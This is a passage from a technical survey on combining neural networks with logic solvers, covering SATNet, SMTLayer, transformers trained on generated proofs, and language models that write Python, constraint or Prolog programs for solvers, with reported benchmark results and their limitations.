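SATNet solves a relaxed problem in the forward pass too, so the layer is not exact. It represents each true-or-false variable as a vector of length 1 and compares it with a fixed "truth" vector. A variable is true if its vector points the same way as the truth vector, false if it points the opposite way, and has a 0.5 probability of being true if the two are at a right angle. The solver adjusts the unknown vectors one at a time until they reach the optimum of the relaxed problem. Wang, Donti and colleagues can differentiate this optimum much as Amos and Kolter did, because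 it varies smoothly with the inputs and weights.

For ordinary Sudoku, Wang, Donti and colleagues used 729 variables, one for each possible digit in each cell, and trained SATNet on 9,000 puzzles with their solutions. It solved 98.3 per cent of 1,000 new puzzles, while a convolutional network that also received a list of the empty cells solved 15.1 per cent. When they scrambled the order of the variables, SATNet still solved 98.3 per cent and the other network solved none, so SATNet had not relied on the layout of the grid. An OptNet layer made little progress on full-size Sudoku even after several days of training.

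The result that attracted the most attention was visual Sudoku, in which the given digits are handwritten images. A network classifies the images and SATNet fills in the blanks. This system solved 63.2 per cent of new puzzles. Even a perfect solver would reach only about 74.7 per cent, because a puzzle has 36.2 given digits on average and a good digit classifier gets each one right 99.2 per cent of the time. The system seemed to have learned both the digits and the rules from solved puzzles alone.

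*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) showed that SATNet had not learned to read the digits in visual Sudoku without labels. The training loss compared all 81 cells of the output with the solved grid, including the cells given at the start. SATNet copies the given digits straight to its output. These copies are always right in ordinary Sudoku and add nothing to the loss, but in visual Sudoku they are the network's own readings of the images, so the comparison supplied a correct label for every given digit.

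When Chang and colleagues removed the given cells from the loss, accuracy on visual Sudoku fell to 0 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary Sudoku stayed at 97.6 per cent, so there is still evidence that SATNet can learn rules from symbols. Even with the leaked labels, training on visual Sudoku failed completely from eight of ten random starting points. In the two successful runs, the network used the leaked labels to learn to read digits before SATNet began to solve puzzles.

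This failure is worse than a reasoning shortcut, which at least gives correct final answers. The system starts with neither readable digits nor any of the rules. SATNet needs readable digits to learn the rules, but the digit reader can't be trained from solved grids until SATNet has learned some of them.

Chang and colleagues devised a much easier test to study the problem. A network reads one digit, and SATNet only has to learn which of ten outputs goes with each of its ten inputs. Some versions of the system did no better than chance, but with the right settings accuracy reached 99 per cent. Those settings included making the digit reader learn more slowly than SATNet and limiting the number of extra variables, because too many made learning fail entirely.

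Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) proposed a later fix in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*. They first train the digit reader on the images alone, without labels, and add a proofreading step for the solutions. A network can learn from unlabelled images that two handwritten 3s belong together, even if it can't tell that they stand for the number three. SATNet then has a far smaller problem to solve, closer to the matching of inputs and outputs in Chang and colleagues' test.

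### Correcting the network with contradictions

*Grounding Neural Inference with Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Wang, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) returned to an exact solver. Its SMTLayer contains Z3, a widely used SMT solver, and a formula that the designer writes. The layer has no trainable parameters. It converts each number from the network to "true" if it is positive and "false" otherwise, and Z3 then finds an output that satisfies the formula.

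The backward pass uses the solver to identify which statements contradict each other. These form an unsatisfiable core, a set of statements that cannot all be true together. The method needs a core in which removing any statement ends the contradiction. To see how this produces a gradient, suppose the formula for the family record states that Ann's grandchild is Cal exactly when her child is Bob, and Eve exactly when her child is Rob.

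1. The network gives `bob` a positive score and `rob` a negative one. The solver returns Cal.
2. The label is Eve. Since every output is either true or false, the gradient of the loss is enough to work out the correct output: "Cal" should be false and "Eve" true.
3. The solver checks the network's readings against the formula and the correct output. "The child is not Rob" contradicts "the grandchild is Eve", so this reading forms a core.
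4. The software treats "Rob" as if it had the label "true" and applies the ordinary loss. This raises the score of `rob`. The score of `bob` is not in the core, so its gradient is zero for now.

Unlike the second-run method, this works no matter how far the score of `rob` is below the threshold. But a core does not always identify the mistake. Suppose two digits are labelled as different, but the network reads both as 1. Neither reading alone contradicts the label, so the core contains both, and training pushes both scores towards 0 even though only one reading is wrong.

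Wang, Vijayakumar and colleagues also describe a version that needs more computation, in which the solver keeps the readings with the most confident scores that fit the correct answer and reverses the rest. They prove that this version trains as well as labelled symbols would if every correct answer fits exactly one reading and the network meets certain conditions. The proof does not cover digit addition, because most sums fit several readings. This version had no advantage in their experiments, so they trained with cores.

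*Learning Modulo Theories* (Fredrikson, Lu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, includes results for a conventional network without a solver. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new examples. Scallop, the probabilistic Datalog system, could not express the rules of the last three tasks.

| Task and training data | SMTLayer | SATNet | Scallop | Conventional network |
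|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two digits, trained only on pairs of equal digits | 98.1 | 10.0 | 33.7 | 10.0 |
| Adding two digits, trained on all pairs | 98.5 | 96.7 | 98.6 | 98.3 |
| Solving *ax* + *b* = *c*, each digit as a separate image | 98.2 | 19.6 | 18.7 | 24.1 |
| Solving *ax* + *b* = *c*, whole equation as one image | 25.4 | 18.6 | 21.3 | 25.4 |
| Liar's puzzle, in English | 86.1 | 84.6 | – | 54.2 |
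| Visual Sudoku, a tenth of the training puzzles | 66.0 | 0.0 | – | 0.0 |
| Visual Sudoku, all the training puzzles | 79.1 | 63.2 | – | 0.0 |

The first row shows the benefit of supplying the rules. A network trained only on sums such as 3 + 3 has no examples to teach it 3 + 5, but SMTLayer only has to learn to read the digits. The comparison with SATNet is less fair, because SATNet has to learn the rules from the same data. SATNet's 63.2 per cent on visual Sudoku also comes from the original paper, where leaked labels helped it. SMTLayer did not have this help and started from Topan, Rolnick and Si's training on unlabelled images.

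SMTLayer scored 79.1 per cent on visual Sudoku, above the supposed limit of 74.7 per cent, which was based on the assumption that one misread digit ruins the puzzle. In the tests, SMTLayer could override the least confident readings when the digits broke the rules of Sudoku, so the solver could correct some of the network's mistakes.

The two equation rows use the same rules but have very different results. With separate images, the network reads one digit at a time. With a single image, it has to produce all the digits at once, and it learned quirks in the training data, where *a* always equalled *b* and *x* was always odd. The exact solver gave no improvement over the conventional network because the readings it received were wrong.

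Running a solver during training is also slow. One pass through all the visual Sudoku puzzles took 1,199 seconds with SMTLayer and 86.5 seconds with SATNet. But SMTLayer needed only five passes after its initial training, while SATNet needed 100.

### From reading digits to reading language

The liar's puzzle is the closest of these tests to a language task. Each puzzle has three sentences, such as "Alice says that Bob is innocent". One of the three speakers is guilty and lies, and the other two tell the truth. A small recurrent network reads each sentence word by word and produces seven true-or-false values: three for the speaker, three for the person spoken about, and one for whether the sentence is an accusation. The solver then finds the guilty person.

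The sentences came from five ways of introducing a speaker and five ways of stating guilt or innocence, so the network had very little English to learn. Fredrikson and colleagues chose training data that did not fully determine the rules and expected only SMTLayer to succeed, but SATNet came within two percentage points of SMTLayer and took about a tenth of the time per pass. The test is therefore weak evidence that a language system needs an exact solver with rules written in advance.

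A language model could use some of these methods directly. Choosing the highest-scoring token is the same kind of problem as choosing the option that minimizes an objective, so a substitute gradient can pass through the choice of a token or symbol. Learning to write a whole program this way is harder. Changing one token of a Prolog program often stops it from running, and even a valid change may not affect the answer. A gradient that treats each token separately gives little information about which combination of changes would help.

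Unsatisfiable cores avoid this problem by working on the meaning of the symbols, but they require a fixed list of true-or-false statements and a formula that connects them. Seven values are enough for the liar's puzzle because every sentence has the same form. In an ordinary conversation, a user can introduce new people, relations and rules at any time, so the designer cannot write the formula beforehand. Wang, Vijayakumar and colleagues name the conversion to true-or-false values as a main limitation of their method because it discards information about the network's confidence.

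They also tested language models on Sudoku puzzles written as text. Z3 solved every puzzle, in 0.05 seconds each. GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned on a million puzzles, solved 14.3 per cent on the first attempt and 66.1 per cent within 100 attempts. GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning, solved 0.3 per cent. These models are far weaker than those of 2026, so the comparison is mainly useful for showing the solver's speed and reliability.

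Even 0.05 seconds per solver call is slow for training a language model. At one call per token, a training step of a million tokens would need about 14 hours of solver time on a single CPU core. SMT solvers run on CPUs, while the rest of the network runs on GPUs that process many examples in parallel. A practical system would have to call the solver at only a few points in a text, and the model would have to learn which ones. A gated calculator, a much simpler exact module inside a language model, avoids most of this delay because arithmetic needs no search.

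SATNet failed at visual Sudoku because its digit reader began with random weights and had no way to learn what the images meant. A pretrained language model has an advantage over the networks in these experiments because it has already learned a great deal about which words and phrases mean the same thing, much as Topan, Rolnick and Si's digit reader had learned which images belong together. It could also label some of the symbols itself before training with the solver begins, though its mistakes would then become part of the training data.

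## Transformers trained to imitate a logic solver, 2020 to 2026

A solver layer has to run every time the network does, and it passes back no useful gradient. Running the solver only before training avoids both problems. The solver produces logic problems with their answers, or with every step of their proofs, and the network learns to imitate them using the usual loss. However, nothing guarantees that the network's answers are correct.

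The networks in these experiments are transformers, the design used in nearly all modern language models. Their layers use attention to combine information from different tokens, so a fact in one sentence can affect how the network represents a rule in another.

### Learning the answers

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, trained RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, to classify a statement as true or false given a set of facts and rules in English. They called the resulting models RuleTakers. A program generated random sets of up to 16 facts and 9 rules, derived everything that followed from them, and used templates to turn the results into English. For example, if Bob is big, big people are rough, and all rough people are green, then "Bob is green" is true. As in Prolog, a statement that did not follow counted as false.

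"Bob is green" takes two deductions, so it has a depth of 2. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models trained on questions up to different depths.

| Greatest depth in training | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 36.8 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 98.8 | 71.1 | 43.4 | 37.2 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 97.6 |

Guessing would score about 50 per cent, but some models did much worse. When a model misses the proof that Bob is green, it rejects "Bob is green" and accepts "Bob is not green", so it gets both wrong. Only the model trained on proofs up to depth 3 stayed accurate on longer ones. The models also scored above 90 per cent on five of six variants of hand-written rule problems. On rules that people had rephrased in more natural English, the best earlier model scored 66 per cent, and training on such rules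 raised this to 98 per cent.

Clark and colleagues claimed only that the network reproduced a formal reasoner's answers, and left open whether it was reasoning. Randomly generated problems are not necessarily hard. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) shows that RuleTaker's language can express any 3SAT formula, a standard form of the problem that SAT solvers address. The paper uses random 3SAT formulas to find harder rule sets.

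### Learning the steps

In *Propositional Reasoning via Neural Transformer Language Models* (2022), Tomasic, Romero and colleagues trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 to write out whole proofs. A Prolog program generated small logic programs, ran a query on each, and recorded the steps. These logic programs had no variables or recursion, so every proof was finite.

When trained on 1,000 examples, GPT-2 wrote 66 per cent of new proofs exactly right. It got all of them right when each recorded step also repeated the goals still to be proved. Without this repetition, GPT-2 had to reconstruct the list of goals from earlier text, whereas a Prolog engine always stores it. When trained on 10,000 examples, GPT-2 also learned proofs that involved "or", "not" and backtracking.

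A further test suggested that GPT-2 had not simply learned the procedure. After training only on rules with ten conditions, it scored 99 per cent on rules with 11 or 12 but 68 per cent on rules with ten or fewer. Shorter rules should be easier for a system that works through the goals one by one. GPT-2 often ended the proof in the wrong place. GPT-3 scored 100 per cent on both tests after training on the smallest dataset.

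Feng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models can be Logical Solvers*, wanted to avoid a common failure of tool use, where the model writes a program the solver cannot run. The open model Vicuna-13B wrote runnable programs for only 17 per cent of the problems in ProofWriter, a dataset similar to RuleTaker's. Feng and colleagues modified the solver pyke to print every action. Given the rule that anyone blue and quiet is green, pyke might set the variable x to Dave and record the new fact that Dave is green. It would then set x to Fiona, find that she is not quiet, and backtrack.

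GPT-4 translated the training problems into logic for the solver pyke. Feng and colleagues discarded the translations that did not run and used the rest to fine-tune models with 13 billion parameters. The resulting system, LoGiPT, reads a problem in English, writes its facts and rules in symbols, imitates the solver until it has listed everything that follows from them, and checks the question against the list. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In Logic-LM, GPT-4 writes a program and a real solver runs it.

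| System | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|
| LoGiPT, best version for each dataset | 89.5 | 96.4 |
| Logic-LM with GPT-4 | 79.7 | 83.2 |
| GPT-4 with a chain of thought | 68.1 | 98.8 |

LoGiPT had an advantage over GPT-4 in this comparison because it was trained on 41,433 ProofWriter problems or 15,940 PrOntoQA problems, while GPT-4 was given only a few examples. Training on both datasets together lowered the best PrOntoQA score from 96.4 to 91.0. Feng and colleagues found that the datasets phrase their rules differently, one mostly with "every A is B" and the other with "if someone is A, then they are B". A solver would treat the two phrasings alike if it received them in logical form.

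Rewriting the recorded steps in plain English reduced accuracy on ProofWriter to between 52 and 66 per cent, so the symbols clearly helped. Removing the lines about failure and backtracking had less effect, improving two of the three models by about three percentage points and making the third about two points worse. LoGiPT still has to translate the text into symbolic rules. It cannot fail on a syntax error, because no program has to run, but it can mistranslate a rule and then reason from the wrong version.

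### High scores from the wrong cues

These experiments mostly tested models on problems from the same generators as the training data. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed how misleading such tests can be. Its problems use 5 to 30 adjectives, such as "happy", each true or false of one person. Each rule has one to three conditions, and the proofs are at most six steps deep. All the sentences follow a fixed template, so the language itself presents no difficulty.

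Zhang and colleagues first proved that BERT, the transformer they tested, was large enough for the task. They set its weights by hand so that the first layer reads the problem and each later layer applies the rules once, much like a round in Hölldobler and Kalinke's network. This version answered every problem up to depth 10 correctly. They then trained an ordinary BERT on problems from two generators. The "rules first" generator picks facts and rules at random and computes what follows from them. The "answers first" generator randomly sets each adjective to true or false and then picks facts and rules that fit. Both can produce every problem in the set, but with different frequencies.

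| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

The laws of logic are the same for both generators, so a network that had learned them would do equally well on problems from either. BERT trained on a mixture of the two scored 95.6 per cent at depth 6 on new problems from that mixture, but 55.2 per cent after Zhang and colleagues changed the "answers first" generator slightly to allow more alternative proofs.

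BERT had learned statistical cues instead, such as the number of rules. Adding a rule can make a statement provable but never make a provable one unprovable, so the answer is more often "true" when there are many rules. Among "rules first" problems with 80 rules, the answer was "true" 92.7 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues built a balanced set in which the number of rules, up to 80, did not help predict the answer. On this set, the original model's accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.5 to 88.3 per cent, so it had been relying on the cue. A model trained on the balanced set scored 68.1 per cent on "answers first" problems at depth 6, compared with 57.3 per cent for the original model.

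Removing every cue is impractical because cues can combine to predict the answer more strongly. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8 per cent have the answer "true". Among those that also have 58 rules of a certain average length, the figure is 99.1 per cent, and balancing the answers for that combination alone would require generating more than 55 times as many problems.

This result weakens the evidence from RuleTaker, whose longer proofs came from the same generator as the shorter ones. It applies less directly to LoGiPT, because BERT had to answer in a single pass without writing any steps.

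### Deduction inside the layers

In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) repeated the test with small transformers trained from scratch on "rules first" problems. A plain eight-layer network that answered directly scored 87.9 per cent on new problems of that kind and 56.8 per cent on "answers first" problems. When it wrote out the proof before answering, it scored 95.4 and 81.1 per cent, which narrowed the gap from 31.1 to 14.3 percentage points.

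They then made three changes to the training:

- For each problem, software made a near-copy with the opposite answer but almost the same number of facts and rules. This cut the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02.
- Each token in a typical language model can use only the tokens before it, so a rule cannot take account of a fact that comes later. Vompa and Tammet lifted this restriction within the problem statement.
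- The same network learned both to answer directly and to write out the proof. It could not see the proof while giving the direct answer, but both tasks shaped the same weights.

With all three changes, adding layers steadily improved the network's direct answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on "answers first" problems, after training on "rules first" problems with at most 30 statements and a depth of 6.

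| Network | Depth 0 to 6 | Depth 7 to 12 | Depth 7 to 12, up to 60 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, direct answer | 85.7 | 62.7 | 55.4 |
| 32 layers, direct answer | 99.6 | 72.0 | 59.7 |
| 128 layers, direct answer | 100.0 | 93.2 | 78.0 |
| 128 layers, proof written first | 99.9 | 98.3 | 83.0 |

A transformer can therefore learn deduction that carries over to a different generator. The written proofs were essential. Without them, networks with 16 and 32 layers scored 53.9 and 61.6 per cent on the easiest column, below the eight-layer network's 65.6 per cent. Applying a single layer eight times also helped, averaging 95.9 per cent compared with 89.1 per cent for eight separate layers of the same design. Deduction repeats the same operation, which a reused layer has to learn only once.

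The trained networks use their layers far less efficiently than Zhang and colleagues' hand-built network, which needs about one layer per deduction. Networks that answered directly needed 48 layers to stay within one percentage point of the accuracy of those that wrote out proofs, at every proof depth up to 6. Proofs longer than those in training remained harder. The task was simpler than reading English because the input marked each symbol as a fact, a condition or a conclusion.

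Vompa and Tammet also tested open language models with about 30 billion parameters, without special training. From depth 2 onwards, the models' direct answers to "answers first" problems were no more accurate than guessing. With a chain of thought, Qwen 3 scored above 90 per cent on problems from both generators.

### Running programs one step at a time

In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) got around the limit imposed by a fixed number of layers by training a transformer to execute programs one small step at a time. They designed a small language, MicroPy, that can express any computation. The network reads the program, the current values of its variables and the list of unfinished calls, then writes the next step. Software outside the network, called PENCIL, inserts that step and deletes each call's intermediate steps once the call has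 a result. A run can therefore last thousands of steps while the text stays within the network's 4,096-token limit.

One of the test programs is a SAT solver that uses backtracking. It sets a variable to true and continues with the rest. If the formula fails, it undoes every change made since then and tries false. This removes the failed branch from the text, where it would remain in an ordinary chain of thought.

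Xu and colleagues trained the 59.5-million-parameter network on random programs, each limited to 128 lines of recorded steps. They tested it on 252 of their own programs, which copied or flipped bits, added, multiplied, and checked or solved SAT problems. The network predicted every token correctly in all 252, the longest of which ran for 7,552 lines.

The statistical cues that misled BERT are much less useful here. The number of rules can help predict whether a statement is true, but not which variable to look up next. MicroPy also has only a few kinds of step, so random programs can cover them all. Xu and colleagues ensured this by designing the generator to include two patterns they expected to cause trouble. When they trained on data with too few examples of these patterns, the network made mistakes. In one case, it replaced one object's name with another while copying a list of 52 assignments,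 but got the rest right. The output still looked valid, so nothing signalled the error. The other case involved functions without arguments, where seven wrong tokens in 3,544 steps were enough to make the program fail.

The perfect score comes from one training run and from programs whose current state fits into 4,096 tokens. The SAT problems had at most four variables, and therefore at most 16 combinations to try, yet the longest run took 5,020 lines. A conventional solver would finish such a problem almost instantly. MicroPy has no built-in unification. Someone could write a Prolog engine in it, but Xu and colleagues did not test one. Other researchers avoid the dependence on training examples by writing an interpreter's steps directly into the weights.

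### Derivations before language

Xu and colleagues' network can run MicroPy but cannot hold a conversation. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) used formal proofs as a first stage in training a language model. They collected 247 inference rules, such as "if P then Q" and "P" together give "Q". A program applied the rules backwards from a conclusion to find premises for it. The language model then learned to predict each step from the premises, the earlier steps and the goal.

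After about 2.5 billion tokens of this, Cheng and colleagues discarded the output layer and the vectors for the logical symbols, since English needs a different vocabulary. They kept the layers in between and trained the whole network on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The model had 254 million parameters. For comparison, they trained one model on the web text alone and two that began with simpler symbolic exercises.

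| First stage of training | Average accuracy on 17 language tasks (per cent) | Perplexity on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | 87.4 | 11.074 |
| Matching brackets | 80.3 | 11.074 |
| Sorting and set operations | 76.8 | 11.088 |
| None | 77.3 | 11.183 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Starting with formal proofs lowered it by only 1 per cent, no more than starting with matching brackets did. The difference on the language tasks was much larger. The model that started with proofs reached 80 per cent accuracy after 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than the model without a first stage. However, Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with a symbolic first stage had reached 80 per cent, which may have favoured those models. The tasks covered word forms, operations on strings of letters, and reading comprehension.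 None required a proof, so the results do not show whether the model could still carry out a deduction after it had learned English.

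## Language models that write a program for a solver to run, 2021 to 2024

A language model that imitates a solver can make a mistake at any step of a deduction. Instead, the model can write only the program and leave the deduction to a real solver. CHILL divided the work this way in the 1990s, but it needed an expert's Prolog query for every training question. Large language models are already trained on a great deal of code, so they often need only a few worked examples in the prompt.

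### From a word problem to an answer

Yang, Chen and Tam (2024), in *Arithmetic Reasoning with LLM*, use the example of Weng, who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. To find out how much she earned, a model could write this program:

```
:- use_module(library(clpq)).
earn(weng, 12).
work(weng, 50).
solve(Pay) :-
    earn(weng, Hourly),
    work(weng, Minutes),
    {Pay = Hourly * Minutes / 60}.
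```

The first line loads a library that solves equations exactly, and the braces mark an equation for it. The whole process has four steps:

1. The model reads the problem and writes the program.
2. Ordinary software passes the program to a Prolog engine with the query `solve(Pay)`. The engine finds that Hourly is 12 and Minutes is 50, solves the equation and returns `Pay = 10`.
3. If the engine stops with an error, for example because a full stop is missing after the first fact, the software gives the error message to the model, which writes a corrected program. The software repeats this until the program runs or a limit is reached.
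4. The model, or a fixed rule, turns the result into a sentence: Weng earned $10.

The third step catches only programs that do not run. If the model makes a translation error, such as omitting the division by 60, the program still runs and the engine returns 600.

These systems do not need gradients to pass through the solver. Most of them guide the model with examples in the prompt instead of training it for the task. Developers who do train the model use correct programs as targets, so the loss does not depend on the solver. Any engine that accepts text will therefore work. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) ran their programs in Python but pointed out that any solver, interpreter or compiler would do.

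### Tool calls and Python programs

The first engines were simpler than Prolog. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues gave a language model a calculator to use on GSM8K, their collection of about 8,800 school maths problems. That year, Maxwell Nye and colleagues used a symbolic program to check generated stories for consistency. Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi note that someone had to write that program's model of the world by hand.

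In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) proposed a general design in which a small trained network, the router, sends each input to the most suitable module, such as a language model, a calculator or a database. To use a calculator, the router must also extract the numbers and the operation from the text. Karpas and colleagues trained a model to do this using only single-digit additions, and it handled additions of up to nine digits without error. Without a calculator, GPT-3 got 80.4 per cent of three-digit additions right and 9.3 per cent of five-digit ones.

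Since the calculator is always correct, every remaining mistake came from the extraction, which produced many errors when the wording changed. A model trained on numbers written as digits was right only 15.6 per cent of the time when the numbers were written as words. Training on numbers written as words worked for both forms.

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to make tool calls in the middle of a sentence, whereas a router decides once, before the answer begins. The model writes each call as text, such as `Calculator(400 / 1400)`. Outside software then pauses the model, runs the call, inserts the result, 0.29, and lets the model continue. The model can then write that 29 per cent of the participants passed a test.

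Schick and colleagues did not have people mark where calls would help. Instead, they created the training data in three steps:

1. A language model, shown a few examples, inserts possible calls into ordinary web text.
2. Software runs all the calls.
3. The software compares the model's loss on the next few words of the original text with and without the result. It keeps a call only if the result lowers the loss by at least a set amount.

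If the result lowers the loss from 2.3 to 0.5 and the threshold is 1.0, the software keeps the call. The model then trains with the usual loss on the text, including the remaining calls.

Toolformer's training procedure selects tool calls that make web text easier to predict, and few of those involve calculation. At a threshold of 1.0, it kept 60,974 examples with Wikipedia searches and 994 with the calculator. Toolformer, which has 6.7 billion parameters, was better than the much larger GPT-3 at completing statements with a missing fact. But it called a neural question-answering tool for 98.1 per cent of those statements, so the result is not evidence about exact solvers. Toolformer could also make only one call per input in these tests, so it could not chain many small calls into a long computation.

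In PAL, the prompt contains a few problems with Python solutions, and the model writes a Python program for the next problem. Gao and colleagues used Codex, a model trained on code, and compared the programs with a chain of thought from the same model. On GSM8K, the programs gave the right answer 72.0 per cent of the time and the chain of thought 65.6 per cent. On GSM-Hard, a version in which they replaced one number in each problem with a random one of up to seven digits, the programs scored 61.2 per cent and the chain of thought 23.1 per cent. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the chain of thought used almost the same words for the large number as for the small one, so the errors were mostly in the arithmetic rather than in the interpretation of the problem.

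Chen, Ma and colleagues developed the same idea at about the same time in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (2022). They found an average gain of around 12 per cent over chain-of-thought prompting on five sets of maths problems and three sets of finance questions.

### Constraints in place of steps

A Python program lists calculations in the order in which the computer should do them, so the model has to work out that order first. This is easy for Weng's pay but harder for one of Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi's problems. When the speaker was half her present age, her father was 30. When she was a third of it, her mother was 25, and when she was a sixth of it, her sister was 7. The four ages now add up to 116. A constraint program can state this directly:

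```
{Father = 30 + Me/2,
 Mother = 25 + 2*Me/3,
 Sister = 7 + 5*Me/6,
 Me + Father + Mother + Sister = 116}
```

The solver returns 18 for the speaker's age. A plain Python program can't start with any of these lines, because every age depends on another unknown age. The model would first have to combine the lines into 3 × Me + 62 = 116 and solve for Me, which is most of the work of solving the problem.

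In *SatLM*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a language model write only each problem's constraints and used the SMT solver Z3 to find the answer. They tested this method on GSM-Sys, the GSM8K problems that people had solved with systems of equations. With Codex, SatLM scored 69.4 per cent, while Python programs scored 43.4 per cent and chain-of-thought prompting scored 46.5 per cent. On GSM8K as a whole, where the order of the steps is usually obvious, SatLM scored 71.8 per cent and Python programs scored 72.7 per cent.

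Writing the constraints accounted for part of the gain, even without a solver. Codex scored 54.5 per cent on GSM-Sys when it wrote the constraints and then solved them itself in words, eight points more than with an ordinary chain of thought. Using Z3 to solve them added another 15 points. Ye and colleagues examined 40 problems that Codex solved only with Z3 and found that most of its mistakes on GSM-Sys were in planning rather than arithmetic.

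Two other systems from 2023 apply the method to logic. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) uses a different engine for each type of problem. The model writes Prolog-style facts and rules for simple deduction, first-order logic for statements that Prolog's clauses cannot express, and constraints for puzzles about order or scheduling. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses only first-order logic, which it passes to the theorem prover Prover9. The model writes ten translations of each problem, Prover9 runs them all, and the system returns the most common answer.

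The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each system and for the same model using a chain of thought. LogicalDeduction consists of puzzles about the order of objects, and FOLIO contains problems that experts wrote in natural English.

| System | Language the model writes | Engine | Model and test | With the engine | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL, Gao and colleagues | Python | Python interpreter | Codex, GSM8K | 72.0 | 65.6 |
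| SatLM, Ye and colleagues | Constraints | Z3 | Codex, GSM-Sys | 69.4 | 46.5 |
| Logic-LM, Pan and colleagues | One of four, here constraints | One of four, here python-constraint | GPT-4, LogicalDeduction | 87.6 | 75.3 |
| LINC, Olausson and colleagues | First-order logic | Prover9 | GPT-4, FOLIO | 72.5 | 75.3 |

The difference in the last row is too small to be statistically significant. On ProofWriter, which uses short, automatically generated sentences, LINC with GPT-4 reached 98.3 per cent, 26 points above chain of thought. FOLIO is harder to translate, and the prover's benefit there depended on the model. StarCoder+, a small open model, gained 14.2 points over chain of thought and GPT-3.5 gained about 8, while GPT-4 gained nothing. Experiments from 2025 onwards test whether a solver still helps models that reason much better in words.

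### What an engine can detect

Pan and colleagues measured how often GPT-4's programs ran, and found that all of them did on LogicalDeduction. On FOLIO, 79.9 per cent ran at first, and 85.8 per cent ran after the model used the error messages to correct them. These corrections did not make the programs more faithful to the text. Of the programs that ran, 80.4 per cent gave the right answer before correction and 79.9 per cent after it. In one program, GPT-4 had confused "above" with "below", and the engine ran it without reporting an error and returned a wrong answer.

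On questions from the US law school admission test, only 32.6 per cent of GPT-4's programs ran before repair. Logic-LM uses chain of thought to answer when a program fails, so most of its answers to these questions did not come from a solver. Its overall score of 43.0 per cent, compared with 35.1 for chain of thought alone, is therefore a poor measure of how well GPT-4 translates such questions into programs.

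A constraint solver can detect some translation errors that a Python interpreter cannot. If a problem should have exactly one answer, the translation is wrong when its constraints contradict each other, as *x* = *y* + 1 and *y* = *x* + 1 do, or when several answers satisfy them. In both cases, SatLM can decline to answer. On CLUTRR, a set of questions about family relationships, it answered 76.0 per cent of the questions and got 89.9 per cent of those right. Python programs answered 79.9 per cent and got 73.7 per cent of those right. The check would not catch the missing division by 60 in Weng's program, because the program without it is consistent and has a single answer, 600.

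Translation into first-order logic has a related weakness, since it can leave out facts that every reader knows. In an example from Olausson and colleagues, the premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read the book *Walden*. GPT-4 translated the second premise as `Reads(Harry, Walden)` but included no formula for Harry being a person or *Walden* being a book. Prover9 therefore could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge and returned "uncertain".

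Because of omissions like these, LINC answered "true" or "false" less often than the chain of thought did. With GPT-4 on FOLIO, 93 per cent of LINC's "true" or "false" answers were right, compared with 81 per cent for the chain of thought. But LINC correctly identified only 60 per cent of the statements that were true or false, compared with 75 per cent for the chain of thought. The chain of thought tended to draw conclusions that did not follow. For example, from the premise that students with a certain visa need a work permit, GPT-4 concluded that a student who needs a permit must have that visa.

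The two methods also often failed on different problems. Of 182 problems, LINC got 50 wrong and chain of thought got 45 wrong, but only 21 problems defeated both. Olausson and colleagues did not build a system to choose between the two methods' answers, but one that always chose correctly would have scored about 88 per cent.

### Fifty-five problems for Prolog

Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi tried to reduce such omissions by having the model reason in comments between the lines of Prolog. A comment can record a fact that the problem only implies, for example that a four-digit number doesn't start with zero, and the next line then states it as a constraint.

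They also changed how errors are handled. If a program fails, the software asks the model for a new one without showing it the error message, slightly increases the randomness in the choice of words, and accepts the answer of the first program that runs. This is simpler than repair but, like repair, doesn't catch a program that runs and gives a wrong answer. LINC's majority vote at least requires several translations to agree.

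For their main test they wrote 55 problems by hand, so that no model could have seen them in training. The problems need only basic arithmetic, but each has its own pattern of reasoning. Fifteen served as examples in the prompts and 40 as the test. In one, Bob is seventh in a queue and four people stand between him and Alex. Sam is directly in front of Bob, Frank is directly behind Alex, and two people stand between Sam and Frank. In words, GPT-4 considered only the case where Alex is behind Bob. A Prolog program can state both cases, and the engine handles them by backtracking:

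1. It puts Alex in 12th place, so Frank is 13th.
2. Sam is sixth, which leaves six people between Sam and Frank instead of two. The attempt fails.
3. The engine goes back and puts Alex in second place. Frank is then third, with two people between him and Sam, so the answer is second.

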